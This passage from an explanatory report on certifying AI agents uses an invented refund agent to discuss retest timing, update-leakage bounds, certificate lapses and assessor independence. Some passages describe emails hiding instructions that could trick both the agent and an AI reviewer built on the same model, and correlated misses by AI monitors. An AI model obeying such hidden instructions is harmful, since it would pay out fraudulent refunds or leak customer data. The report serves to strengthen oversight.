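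Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which makes the kind of automated defence that the paper recommends. The paper also covers attacks on ordinary products, not AI agents. Its reasoning still applies to the refund agent, because if someone publishes a new way to hide instructions in an email, last month's adversarial tests won't cover it.

The scheme owner is best placed to watch for new attacks, since one person can do it for every certified agent. The owner could send each new attack to all assessors and set a deadline for testing it. The retailer's software limits would contain the damage in the meantime.

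### The gap between tests

If the assessor tests the agent every quarter, a change made at a random time will run untested for about 45 days on average. The refund agent handles 40,000 tasks a month, so it would complete about 60,000 tasks in that time.

| Time between tests | Average time a change runs untested | Tasks in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 240,000 |
| 3 months | 45 days | 60,000 |
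| 1 month | 15 days | 20,000 |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 4,700 |

The worst case is twice the average. A change on the day after a quarterly test would run for 120,000 tasks.

Most agents change more than once a quarter. If an assessor retests an agent every quarter and changes arrive at random about once a month, the live agent will differ from the last tested version about two-thirds of the time.

Testing after each change closes most of this gap, but costs more.

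Example (invented):

The retailer makes 12 changes a year, and a targeted retest costs $3,000. One of the changes raises the agent's error rate from 1 in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 100.

With quarterly tests alone, the harmful change would cause about 540 extra mistakes before the next test. If each mistake were a wrong refund at the limit, the total loss would be $108,000. Retesting all 12 changes before release would cost $36,000 and would prevent that loss if the retest found the fault.

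The retests pay for themselves if the harmful change raises the mistake rate by at least 0.3 percentage points, because the added mistakes would then cost at least 60,000 × 0.003 × $200 = $36,000, the cost of the retests. If the change doubled the rate to 2 in 1,000, it would cost at most $12,000, and the retailer would spend at least three times as much on retests as it saved in refunds. If sorting the changes first showed that four of the 12 could not affect any finding, skipping those retests would cut the bill to $24,000.

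These figures leave out harms that money can't reverse, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger. For those, a retest may be worthwhile even if it costs more than it saves.

A trigger also works only if someone notices and reports the change. The model's provider might update it without telling the retailer, or an employee might forget to report a new setting. The scheme should keep the quarterly tests to help catch unreported changes.

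### Declaring where an update may change decisions

When a company updates a model, it usually means to change some decisions and leave the rest alone. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, developed a way to check whether it succeeded:

1. Before training the update, the developer describes the region of requests where decisions may change. It publishes a digital fingerprint of the description, so that nobody can quietly redraw the region later.
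2. After training, the operator runs the old and new versions on the same requests. The new version runs in the background and takes no real actions.
3. The operator counts how often the two versions disagree outside the region. Usama and Qadir call this rate the leakage.
4. A statistical test shows whether the leakage is below a chosen limit.

In symbols, the leakage for a declared region *E* is

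λ(*E*) = P(old decision ≠ new decision | the request is outside *E*)

The method compares two versions with each other, so it doesn't require knowing the correct decisions. The developer has to fix the region before seeing which decisions changed. Otherwise, it could draw the region around all of them and report no leakage. It also has to report the region's size, since a region that covers all requests has no leakage by definition.

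Unlike ordinary tests, the statistical test allows the operator to check the results continuously and stop once the evidence is strong enough. In a simulation with a leakage limit of 2%, an ordinary bound recalculated every five requests wrongly passed 33% of updates whose leakage was at the limit, although its intended error rate was 5%.

If the two versions never disagree outside the region, the general form of the test can certify the 2% limit after 451 requests, and the form that fixes the limit in advance can do so after 172. If the true leakage is 1%, the general form typically needs 2,340 requests and the fixed-limit form 1,070. The refund agent handles more than 1,300 tasks a day, so even the largest of these samples would take about two days.

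### What the experiments found

Usama and Qadir tested updates to models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions in eleven subject areas. One update trained a model on medical questions, another on legal questions, and a third taught it to label science and technology news as business.

Most of the effects fell outside the declared regions. The subject and news-filing updates, trained with LoRA, a cheap and common method, kept only about 7% to 36% of their changed decisions inside the region. The remedy that worked best was anchoring, which trains the new version to match the old one's decisions on a sample of other questions. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two main models, were:

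| Update | Leakage with ordinary training | Leakage with anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Legal questions | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| News filing | 21.8% | 1.6% |

A company that looked only at average accuracy would have missed much of this. The ordinary medical update raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of the decisions there switched between right and wrong.

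The news update leaked so much partly because "Business" was always option C in the news questions, and the model began to choose C elsewhere. Shuffling the options during training reduced the leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%, which was still too high to certify at 5%.

On the two main models, none of the ordinary LoRA updates met a 5% limit. The anchored medical, legal and news updates all met it, after 200 to 1,750 requests. Anchoring preserved the large intended changes but lost part of a small medical improvement on Qwen.

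### What the bound leaves out

A low leakage rate doesn't show that the changes inside the region are correct. Improvements outside the region also count as leakage, so an update that fixes old mistakes there could fail.

An average can hide severe damage to a small group of requests. In one experiment on Qwen, an update meant to change particular facts had an overall leakage of only 5.3% but changed about nine in ten answers to a set of questions about neighbouring facts. The retailer should test important groups of requests separately, such as claims from customers who have had a parcel stolen before.

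The method works for decisions but not for free-form text. Running an unchanged model with a different batch size altered the substance of 11% to 21% of its chat replies, so no update could pass. The retailer could use the method to compare decisions to pay, refuse or hand over a claim, but it would need another way to check the emails.

Even for refund decisions, a 5% limit is loose.

Example (invented):

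The retailer declares that an update will change only decisions about damaged goods, which account for 10,000 of the agent's 40,000 monthly tasks. An assessor certifies that leakage is below 5%.

Up to 1,500 of the other 30,000 decisions could still change each month. The retailer's accuracy standard allows only 200 mistakes a month, so the certificate can't show that the agent still meets it. A stricter limit wouldn't solve the problem, since a 1% limit would still allow 300 changed decisions, and Usama and Qadir consider limits much below 1% out of reach with current methods. In the experiments, rerunning the same model changed 0.4% to 1.2% of its decisions.

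The bounds also add up. If an agent receives *T* updates, the total share of requests that fall outside every declared region and get a different decision from the original is at most

leakage₁ + leakage₂ + … + leakage*ₜ*

At 5% per update, this bound becomes useless after about 20 updates, which is less than two years of monthly updates. The agent needs a new assessment well before then.

The method is most useful for choosing which requests to check. An employee could review only those on which the two versions disagree, instead of a random sample in which most decisions are the same. The retailer would need access to both versions, so it should ask the model's provider to keep the old one available during the comparison.

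### Change plans for medical devices

Regulators of medical devices already accept some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan. According to Zietsman, the plan defines the types of change an AI algorithm may undergo and the performance specifications that trigger a new submission. Usama and Qadir report that the EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes a system makes through learning, if the provider specified those changes in the first assessment.

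The retailer could rely on the plan for permission to make a change and use a leakage test as some of the evidence that the change stayed within the plan.

Example (invented):

| Planned change | Test before release | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| New questions to customers about damaged goods | Compare both versions on 3,000 other requests, and check every disagreement | Employees find a new kind of mistake |
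| A second courier | 600 varied claims that involve the new courier's records | The agent gets any of them wrong |
| A minor update to the same model | All refund tests and new adversarial tests | Any floor fails |

The assessor has to approve the plan as part of the original assessment and keep it narrow. If the plan allowed "improvements to customer service", the retailer could add vouchers and raise the refund limit, then claim the assessor had already agreed.

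### Approval that lapses unless someone renews it

Most certificates remain in force until somebody shows a reason to end them. Zietsman contrasts this with DO-330, under which a tool loses its approval after a relevant change unless the applicant shows that it still holds. The standard distinguishes three situations:

| What changed | Does the tool need requalification? | Equivalent for the refund agent (invented) |
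|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | The same version runs with the same settings |
| Only the operating environment | No, if the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply | The retailer moves the agent to another data centre and shows that all connections and settings match |
| The tool itself | Yes, for the parts that an impact analysis identifies | The retailer installs a new model |

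The comparison has limits. DO-330 covers software tools, not the approval of whole aircraft, and Zietsman presents it as an analogy. Aviation's main software standard also assumes that the same input always gives the same output, which language models don't guarantee. The retailer could show that its new data centre has the same settings, but would find it harder to prove that a new model behaves the same way.

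Reversing the burden of proof is still a good idea for agents, because the retailer knows about most changes before anyone else. Hsu and colleagues mention a simple version in a footnote, in which the scheme revokes the profile every *N* days unless the firm reasserts or revalidates it with fresh information. If the retailer had to submit a new copy of its live settings each week, a forgotten tool would go unnoticed for three or four days on average. A signature alone would help much less, because the employee who signed might not know about the tool either.

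### Automatic downgrades

Brundage and colleagues propose certificates whose status changes automatically. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and define what counts as a material change. After such a change, the scheme would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone reviewed it. They designed this for frontier model developers, but it should be easier to apply to a single agent with few settings.

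The hard part is deciding which changes are material. Financial auditors have established thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues found no agreement on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger recertification. Software can reliably detect an update from version 4.1 to 4.2, but not whether the update matters for an agent that handles refunds.

Partial retests and change plans largely answer the reasonable objection that constant downgrades would make certification too expensive. A full AIUC-1 assessment typically takes at least four weeks, so if every monthly update required one, the retailer would spend most of the year without a certificate. Brundage and colleagues also caution auditors against overreacting to changes.

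A more serious objection is that companies might delay security fixes to protect their certificates. The scheme should allow an urgent fix to go live immediately, mark the certificate "under review" and give the retailer a few days to complete the retest. The exception should apply only to changes that tighten a control or repair a fault. Otherwise, the retailer could describe any update as urgent.

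Sudden changes in a certificate's status cause problems for everyone who relies on it. An insurer can't easily price a policy if the status might change without warning, and a payment company might have to stop refunds in the middle of a busy day. The retailer can avoid this for planned changes by telling the assessor in advance and retesting before release. If a floor has failed, though, the scheme should change the status immediately. If the failure lets anyone collect unlimited refunds, for example, giving an insurer ten days' notice would mainly give people more time to collect them.

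### Suspension, withdrawal and public registers

A withdrawal ends a certificate, and a suspension temporarily stops people from relying on it. A restriction keeps the certificate in force for a narrower scope, such as refunds of up to $50.

The AI Act uses all of these. An assessor that finds a system no longer meets the requirements must choose a proportionate response, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the assessor sets. The assessor must give reasons, and the provider can appeal. For ISO/IEC 42001, Sprinto lists serious or uncorrected failures in a surveillance audit as grounds for suspending or withdrawing certification.

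Suspending a certificate or ending it early doesn't protect buyers who never hear about it. An AIUC-1 badge, for example, may stay on a company's website after a suspension. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker, run by an oversight body, that would show each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions and be updated when something material changed. A register of agents could also record each certificate's history.

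Example (invented):

| Date | What happens | Status in the register |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2026 | The scheme issues the certificate | Valid until 31 October 2027, model 4.1 |
| 12 January 2027 | The provider switches the agent to model 4.2 | Suspended: model changed |
| 15 January 2027 | The agent passes a partial retest | Valid until 31 October 2027, model 4.2 |
| 3 March 2027 | The retailer adds a voucher tool | Suspended: new tool |
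| 2 April 2027 | The retailer refuses an assessment of the tool and keeps using it | Withdrawn |

The register should keep withdrawn certificates visible so that buyers can distinguish an agent that lost its certificate from one that never applied.

Software can also check a certificate's status. In the payments example from Hsu and colleagues, the agent's digital credential refers to its profile, so the payments platform can confirm which deployment is calling and what it may do. The retailer's payment processor could use the same link to check the register before accepting a refund request, and send the request to an employee if the certificate was suspended.

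Problems with the assessor can also put a certificate in doubt. Under the AI Act text published by Mishcon de Reya, an assessor that loses some or all of its official designation must tell the affected providers within ten days, and the national authority must assess the effect on the certificates that the assessor issued. A register for agents should therefore name the assessor in every entry, so that buyers can find all the certificates that depend on its work.

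## Keeping the assessor independent

The retailer chooses the assessor of its refund agent, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. The assessor may lose a customer by failing the agent, which gives it a reason to pass a bad agent and possibly keep the customer for years. Schemes routinely call their assessors "independent", but a buyer can't tell from that word which of these pressures the scheme has removed.

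### What to check

A buyer can divide independence into six questions and answer most of them from contracts and technical records.

| Question | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the assessor? | The contract for the assessment | The fee depends on the result, or is too low to cover the tests |
| Who chooses the assessor? | The scheme's rules and the names of earlier assessors | The retailer can replace an assessor after seeing a bad draft |
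| Who wrote the standard? | The scheme's rules for changing it | The company that sells the certificates can relax the requirements |
| Who sells related services? | Other contracts between the two companies | The assessor helped design the controls it now tests |
| Who controls the evidence? | Access rights to the logs | The retailer can edit the payment log before handing it over |
| Do the assessor and the agent rely on the same model? | The model versions that each uses | The assessor's software marks the agent's answers with the agent's own model |

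The first four questions are about whether the assessor has a reason to hide a fault, and the last two are about whether an honest assessor would notice it. A scheme can do well on one group and badly on the other.

### AIUC's roles

AIUC holds most of the roles in its own scheme. The vendor chooses the auditor from those that AIUC has accredited.

| Role | Who has it | How it could weaken an assessment |
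|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC | Easier requirements would attract more applicants |
| Accrediting auditors | AIUC | A strict decision could cost AIUC an auditor that brings in customers |
| Preparing the applicant | AIUC | AIUC helps close gaps, then tests the result of its own advice |
| Technical tests | AIUC | A failure would delay a certificate that AIUC hopes to issue |
| Evidence and report | The auditor | A lenient auditor is more likely to win repeat business |
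| Insurance | AIUC | Every certified agent is a possible insurance customer |

Zack Korman argues that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step, according to Zeltser in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance creates an opposing incentive, because AIUC itself would bear losses on certified agents. The strength of this reply depends on the terms of the insurance policy.

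Example (invented):

A certifier also insures the refund agent. Its policy pays up to $1 million a year and covers only the retailer's own losses.

| What goes wrong | Total loss | The certifier pays | Other people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes 40 wrong refunds a month for a year | $96,000 | $96,000 | Nothing |
| Thieves collect $25,000 a day for four months | $3 million | $1 million | $2 million |
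| The agent sends customers' addresses to strangers | $500,000 | Nothing | $500,000 |

The insurance policy gives the certifier a strong financial reason to find the fault behind the wrong refunds, a weaker one to look for organised fraud, and none to protect the customers' addresses. If a vendor gets the certificate without buying insurance from the certifier, the certifier has none of these incentives.

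Rare losses weaken the reply too. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year, the certifier has a 97% chance of collecting three years of premiums without one. A young company might also fail before it could pay for a disaster that affected many certified agents at once, or it might have passed most of the risk to other insurers.

An insurer benefits from knowing that an agent is risky, but not always from disclosing it. It could charge more to insure a weak agent and still give it the same certificate as a strong one. Buyers would learn more if AIUC published the limits and exclusions of its policies, the share of each loss it bears, and the claims on certified agents.

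The structure gives buyers a reason to check AIUC's work. It does not show that AIUC has certified an agent that should have failed.

### What happened with credit ratings

Zeltser compares AIUC's position to that of credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. This arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite two studies that help separate commercial pressure from simple error.

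Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency that judged the same type of product, securities backed by bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercial team that issued them, and the gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades. This suggests that the agency had the expertise to do better. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

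Rating agencies resemble the auditors more closely than they resemble AIUC, because they did not normally insure the debt they rated. The vendor pays the auditors a fee, and the scheme does not require them to bear any of the agent's losses.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper. An audit team could examine at most 15 factories a year, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

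Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the measurements for a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often didn't take all the readings they reported.

They worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

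- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

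Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention. The changes cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. They also led factories to cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

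Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more truthfully when the factory hadn't hired them, so better auditors don't explain the result.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an assigned auditor could still take a bribe. If factories could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract business. And if the fee didn't cover the measurements, even an assigned auditor would be tempted to invent them.

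Assessing agents differs from auditing factories in Gujarat in two ways. An assessor can test a refund limit again, just as an engineer can measure a chimney again, but "adequate oversight" is a judgement on which two honest assessors might disagree. And while Gujarat could close a factory that refused an audit, a vendor that dislikes its assigned assessor can leave a voluntary scheme and look for an easier one.

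### The accusations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and certificates such as ISO 27001, the international standard for information security. In the March 2026 article *Delve*, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused the company of faking much of this work. The writer was a former client, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve denied the accusations point by point in its *Response to Misleading Claims*.

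| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's reply |
|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review | Licensed auditors test the controls, and they alone issue the final reports and opinions |
| The audit firms approved reports without properly checking them | Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from a network of independent, accredited firms |
| Delve supplied false evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened | The minutes are templates, which customers have to review, change and complete |
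| Delve produced nearly identical reports for its clients | Reports overlap because companies use the same standard controls |

Analytics Drift's *Delve Removed from Y Combinator After Fake Compliance Scandal Rocks AI Startup* (2026) describes an allegation that 493 of 494 Delve reports were 99.8% identical. Shared wording would be normal in the list of controls but much harder to explain in the results of tests at hundreds of different companies.

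The order of the work also matters. Delve itself says that customers receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls. This is harmless if the draft contains only the customer's description of its systems, but not if it already contains the auditors' findings. Dated records of the auditors' tests could settle much of the dispute.

DeepDelver also describes the price falling from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, with an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour security test included. Even if all $6,000 had gone to the security test, the rate would have been $30 an hour. If the account is accurate, the buyer had the same warning sign as in Gujarat, a price too low to cover the work. The writer says the company received only an automated scan, although its public security page listed the full test.

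Delve issued its first denial on 20 March and offered customers free repeat audits four days later, according to TechInformed. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Karun Kaushik then apologised to customers and acknowledged that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network and halted any automation that touched the audits. Kaushik did not accept the allegations, and said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen data and used it in a smear campaign.

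The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. In *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*, Hills reports that Y Combinator's chief executive said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. But Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar described the two as "parting ways". Analytics Drift reported that no regulator had begun formal action by 4 April.

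### A false report or a later incident

While Delve was answering these accusations, attackers put malware into LiteLLM, software that connects applications to AI models. LiteLLM had obtained its security certifications through Delve (TechCrunch, *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware*, 2026). One victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies and confirmed a major breach (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026).

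The malware does not prove that the certifications were false. TechCrunch points out that malware can get past a company with good policies, and that SOC 2 covers those policies but does not guarantee the outcome. The refund agent shows why a buyer has to ask two separate questions.

Example (invented):

| | No incident follows | An overpayment follows |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor tested the refund limit as reported | The report is sound | The report may still be sound. An employee may have turned the limit off the next day |
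| The assessor signed without testing the limit | The report is false, even if the limit works | The report is false, whether or not a test would have found the fault |

Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) gives a possible example of the lower left cell. Scape, a Delve customer, said its controls existed and the open question was whether Delve had properly verified them. Even if Scape is right about its controls, its customers may not have had the independent check they wanted.

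An investigator would compare the cause of the incident with the assessor's dated test results to find out which case applies. An incident is a good reason to check those results, but it isn't enough evidence on its own.

LiteLLM later left Delve and planned to get new certifications through another company, according to Briefly's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach*, job applicants and workers whose data Mercor held filed a proposed class action against Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM, alleging that all three negligently failed to protect that data.

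### When the assessor and the agent share a model

An assessor with no reason to lie can still miss what the agent misses. If an email with hidden instructions tricks the refund agent, it may also trick an AI reviewer built on the same model. Models also tend to rate text more highly when it resembles what they would have written, so the reviewer may rate the agent's explanations too highly.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading three aspects of an audit's independence from 0 to 3. They use "principal" for whoever controls the assessor and "substrate" for the technical components an AI system depends on, such as the model and tools.

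| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model version, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the agent can't edit but its provider can |
| 2 | An outside firm that the organisation pays | A different model family, supplier and tools | Signed logs that an outside witness can use to detect later changes |
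| 3 | Someone else appoints and pays the assessor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI component, and ordinary software repeats the key checks | Records from a protected environment, where the provider can't invent entries |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. For example, a regulator's own auditor would get a 0 if it used the same model as the agent and relied on the agent's account of itself. If either side won't disclose which model it uses, the substrate grade can't exceed 1.

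Example (invented):

The retailer hires an outside firm, which earns a grade of 2 for principal. The firm earns another 2 because it checks signed payment logs held by an outside witness. But it judges the refund decisions with the same model, instructions and tools as the refund agent, so its substrate grade is 0, and so is its overall grade. If the firm switched to another supplier's model and tools, its overall grade would rise to 2.

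The cost of sharing a model depends on how often the agent and the reviewer make the same mistakes. If each misses a share *p* of the faults and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Suppose customers make 1,000 false claims, and the agent and the reviewer each miss 10% of them.

| Correlation between their misses | False claims that get past both |
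|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.44 | About 50 |
| 1 | 100 |

With a correlation of 1, the reviewer catches nothing that the agent missed. The middle figure comes from a study Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. The formula that discounts similar test prompts gives a correlation of about 0.44 for that panel. At that correlation, even 100 judges would be equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones, so adding AI reviewers soon stops helping.

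The judges in that study scored text rather than audited agents, so the correlation could be higher or lower in an audit. Using models from different suppliers should help, but the judges in the study already came from seven model families. The safest approach is to use ordinary software wherever a rule can settle the question. A short program that adds up the refunds on each order doesn't share a language model's weaknesses, although both could rely on the same faulty payment log.

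Ghanem and Al-Bander also require the conclusion to be signed by a named person who has the authority to refuse, and they want each important record to include a statement of what it covers.

Researchers modelled how well different arrangements would find faults that an agent had missed. In the worst case, an outside firm that used the agent's model family and tamper-evident logs found and reported 8.9% of them, while an internal team with a different technical basis and protected records managed 51.6%. The researchers chose the model's inputs, including how often each type of assessor would report a fault, so these figures are not measurements. The order is plausible, but the percentages are not reliable enough to budget on.

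The model also exposed a weakness in the grading. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum of 2 on each axis for high-risk agents, but the internal team, with a 1 for principal, did better in the model than an arrangement that exactly met the minimum. They therefore require all three grades to be published in the report, and they treat the minimums as provisional.

Existing rules focus on the principal. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, covers impartiality. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, it does not cover shared models or whether someone could have altered the evidence. They also report that Britain's audit regulator found that none of the six largest audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality. AI runs and analyses many of the tests for AIUC-1, so buyers should ask which model marks the results and whether the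 certified agent uses the same one.

### Comparing the remedies

Scheme owners have several ways to make assessors more independent, and each leaves part of the problem in place.

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation by an outside body | Someone other than the scheme owner checks assessors' competence and impartiality | Assessors still depend on the companies they assess |
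| Random assignment | Companies can't shop for a lenient assessor | Companies can leave a voluntary scheme, and the assigned assessor needs the right expertise |
| Pooled fees | The company can't reward or punish the assessor through the fee | If the fee is too low, assessors will skip work |
| Rotation | A new assessor may notice what the last one overlooked | The new assessor also wants repeat business, and has to learn the system |
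| Peer review or repeat tests | Other experts can find careless or false work | Competing firms may go easy on one another |
| Publication of failures | Buyers can see how often each assessor fails an applicant | Strict assessors may lose customers |
| Penalties | False reports become more expensive | They deter nobody if nobody detects the false reports |

The Gujarat results support using random assignment, pooled fees and repeat tests together. Rotation and penalties look weaker, because Gujarat already had both when 29% of audits contained false reports. They may still help in a scheme that checks its assessors' work. In the United States, three former heads of the securities regulator testified in favour of mandatory auditor rotation, but the 2002 reform of company audits did not adopt it. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit-rating agencies to agree to be paid in advance.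 This made it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee over a bad rating, but issuers could still choose the agency.

Penalties and repeat tests work best together. If a scheme repeats one in five assessments at random, and a repeat always detects a false report, an assessor who files ten false reports has only an 11% chance of escaping detection. To deter a false report that earns the assessor $10,000, the expected penalty has to exceed that amount, so the penalty itself must be more than $50,000. If the scheme repeated only one in 50, the penalty would have to exceed $500,000, and a small firm might go bankrupt before paying it.

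According to DeepDelver, Delve reassured customers by telling them it had never failed an audit. An assessor with no failures may be lenient, or may let applicants fix every fault before the final decision. The scheme should therefore publish how many applicants failed at first, how many withdrew, and how many passed after repairs.

Repeat tests needn't be expensive.

Example (invented):

A scheme assesses 100 agents a year. Each company pays $40,000 into a pool, and the scheme assigns a qualified assessor at random. A separate laboratory repeats the most important tests on 20 of the agents, at $10,000 each. The repeats cost $200,000, which adds $2,000, or 5%, to each company's bill.

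Assigning assessors will be the hardest remedy for voluntary schemes to introduce, because vendors can go to a competing scheme that lets them choose their own. The retailer's insurer and payment processor could prevent this by accepting only certificates from schemes that assign assessors. Without waiting for them, AIUC could hand the accreditation of auditors to an outside body, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, and pay a laboratory that sells no certificates or insurance to repeat a sample of AIUC's technical tests.

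## Wording the certificate: an attestation is not a guarantee

A badly worded certificate can mislead buyers even when the independent assessor's work was careful. If the wording doesn't distinguish a finding, such as "No order received more than $200 in October", from a promise, such as "the agent will not overpay", a buyer may expect someone to pay when the agent fails, although nobody has agreed to.

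### The parts of a professional opinion

Accountants have a standard form for reporting such findings. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, hired the firm Insight Assurance to examine the software platform it uses to run those tests. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) contains the full opinion, which follows the AICPA's attestation standards.

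| Part | What METR's report contains | What a reader should take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | METR's description of one platform, and the design of its controls, on 1 August 2025 | The opinion doesn't cover METR's other systems |
| Criteria | The AICPA's criteria for security and for describing a system | The opinion doesn't cover the accuracy of METR's tests of AI models |
| Responsibilities | METR runs the controls, writes the description and selects the security criteria. The auditor gives an opinion | METR answers for the platform |
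| Work done | The auditor studied the system, assessed where the description or design might be wrong, and gathered evidence on both | The opinion gives the type of work, but not the result of each test |
| Inherent limitations | People make mistakes and get around controls, and conditions change | An opinion about August is not a forecast |
| Conclusion | The description met its criteria and the controls were suitably designed, "in all material respects" | There may be small faults |
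| Intended readers | METR, its partners, users of the platform and regulators, if they know enough about the system and its controls | Other people should not rely on it |

The conclusion about the controls holds only if METR's controls operated effectively and Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, applied the controls that METR's design relies on. The auditor did not examine Amazon's controls, and a Type 1 report doesn't cover whether METR's own controls work over time. A similar opinion on the refund agent could conclude that the $200 limit was well designed, provided that it worked, so the retailer's insurer would want a Type 2 report.

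The opinion also uses "reasonable assurance" in two senses. The auditor obtained reasonable assurance, meaning strong evidence, about the design of the controls. The controls should give METR reasonable assurance of keeping its security commitments. A marketing department could easily shorten this to "reasonable assurance that our data is secure", which is not what the auditor concluded.

METR's management signed its own statement on the same day, in almost the same words as the auditor's conclusion, so a buyer should check who signed the document.

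Opinions under ISAE 3000 have much the same parts, and one examination can satisfy both sets of standards. The *CDCK 2026 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (Discourse, 2026), on the company behind the Discourse forum software, cites both.

The phrase "in all material respects" needs care when a claim allows no exceptions. Suppose the claim is that no order received more than $200, but one order in October received $205. An accountant might reasonably consider the extra $5 immaterial and give a favourable opinion, even though the claim is false. The scheme should specify which claims a single exception disproves.

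### Opinions, reviews and agreed procedures

An accountant's examination gives reasonable assurance, and a review gives limited assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out steps the client has agreed to and reports the results without an opinion. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* markets this type of report for AI, arguing that SOC reports focus on IT controls and were not built to check whether an AI system is accurate.

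Example (invented):

| Engagement | How the report on the refund limit might read |
|---|---|
| Examination (reasonable assurance) | "In our opinion, the payment system limited refunds to $200 per order, in all material respects, from 1 to 31 October 2026." |
| Review (limited assurance) | "Based on our review, nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that the payment system failed to limit refunds to $200 per order." |
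| Agreed-upon procedures (no opinion) | "We requested a refund of $201 on each of 25 test orders. The payment system rejected all 25. We express no opinion on the limit." |

The second report could follow several days of work or a few short interviews, so a reader needs to look closely at the summary of the work done.

The third report, on agreed-upon procedures, is the most concrete, and an expert might find it the most useful. But the accountant never tried two refunds of $150 on the same order, because that wasn't among the agreed steps. In an examination, the accountant has to decide which tests the conclusion requires, so omitting this one would be the accountant's mistake. With agreed-upon procedures, the reader has to notice that the test is missing.

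### Who pays when the agent fails

Suppose thieves find a way round the refund limit and collect $60,000.

| | What it promises | Who promises it, and to whom | What happens after the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The evidence supports the assessor's conclusion | The assessor, to the report's intended readers | The assessor pays only if its work was careless or dishonest and the law allows a claim |
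| Certification | The agent met the scheme's standard | The scheme, to people who see the mark | The scheme may suspend the certificate, but normally pays nothing |
| Warranty | The product has stated qualities, such as a working refund limit | The vendor, to the retailer | The vendor repairs the agent or pays damages, often up to a cap |
| Insurance | The insurer will pay for specified losses | The insurer, to the policyholder | The insurer pays what the policy covers, after any deductible |
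| Guarantee | A stated outcome will happen | The guarantor, to whoever the guarantee names | The guarantor pays or puts things right, even if nobody was careless |

Companies often use "warranty" and "guarantee" interchangeably, so a buyer should read the remedy as well as the title. If the contract only requires the vendor to fix the software, the retailer still loses the $60,000.

The brands that sell through the retailer's site may have no direct claim under any of these arrangements. If $20,000 of the stolen money was theirs, they would usually have to recover it from the retailer.

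### Why insurance is not evidence of safety

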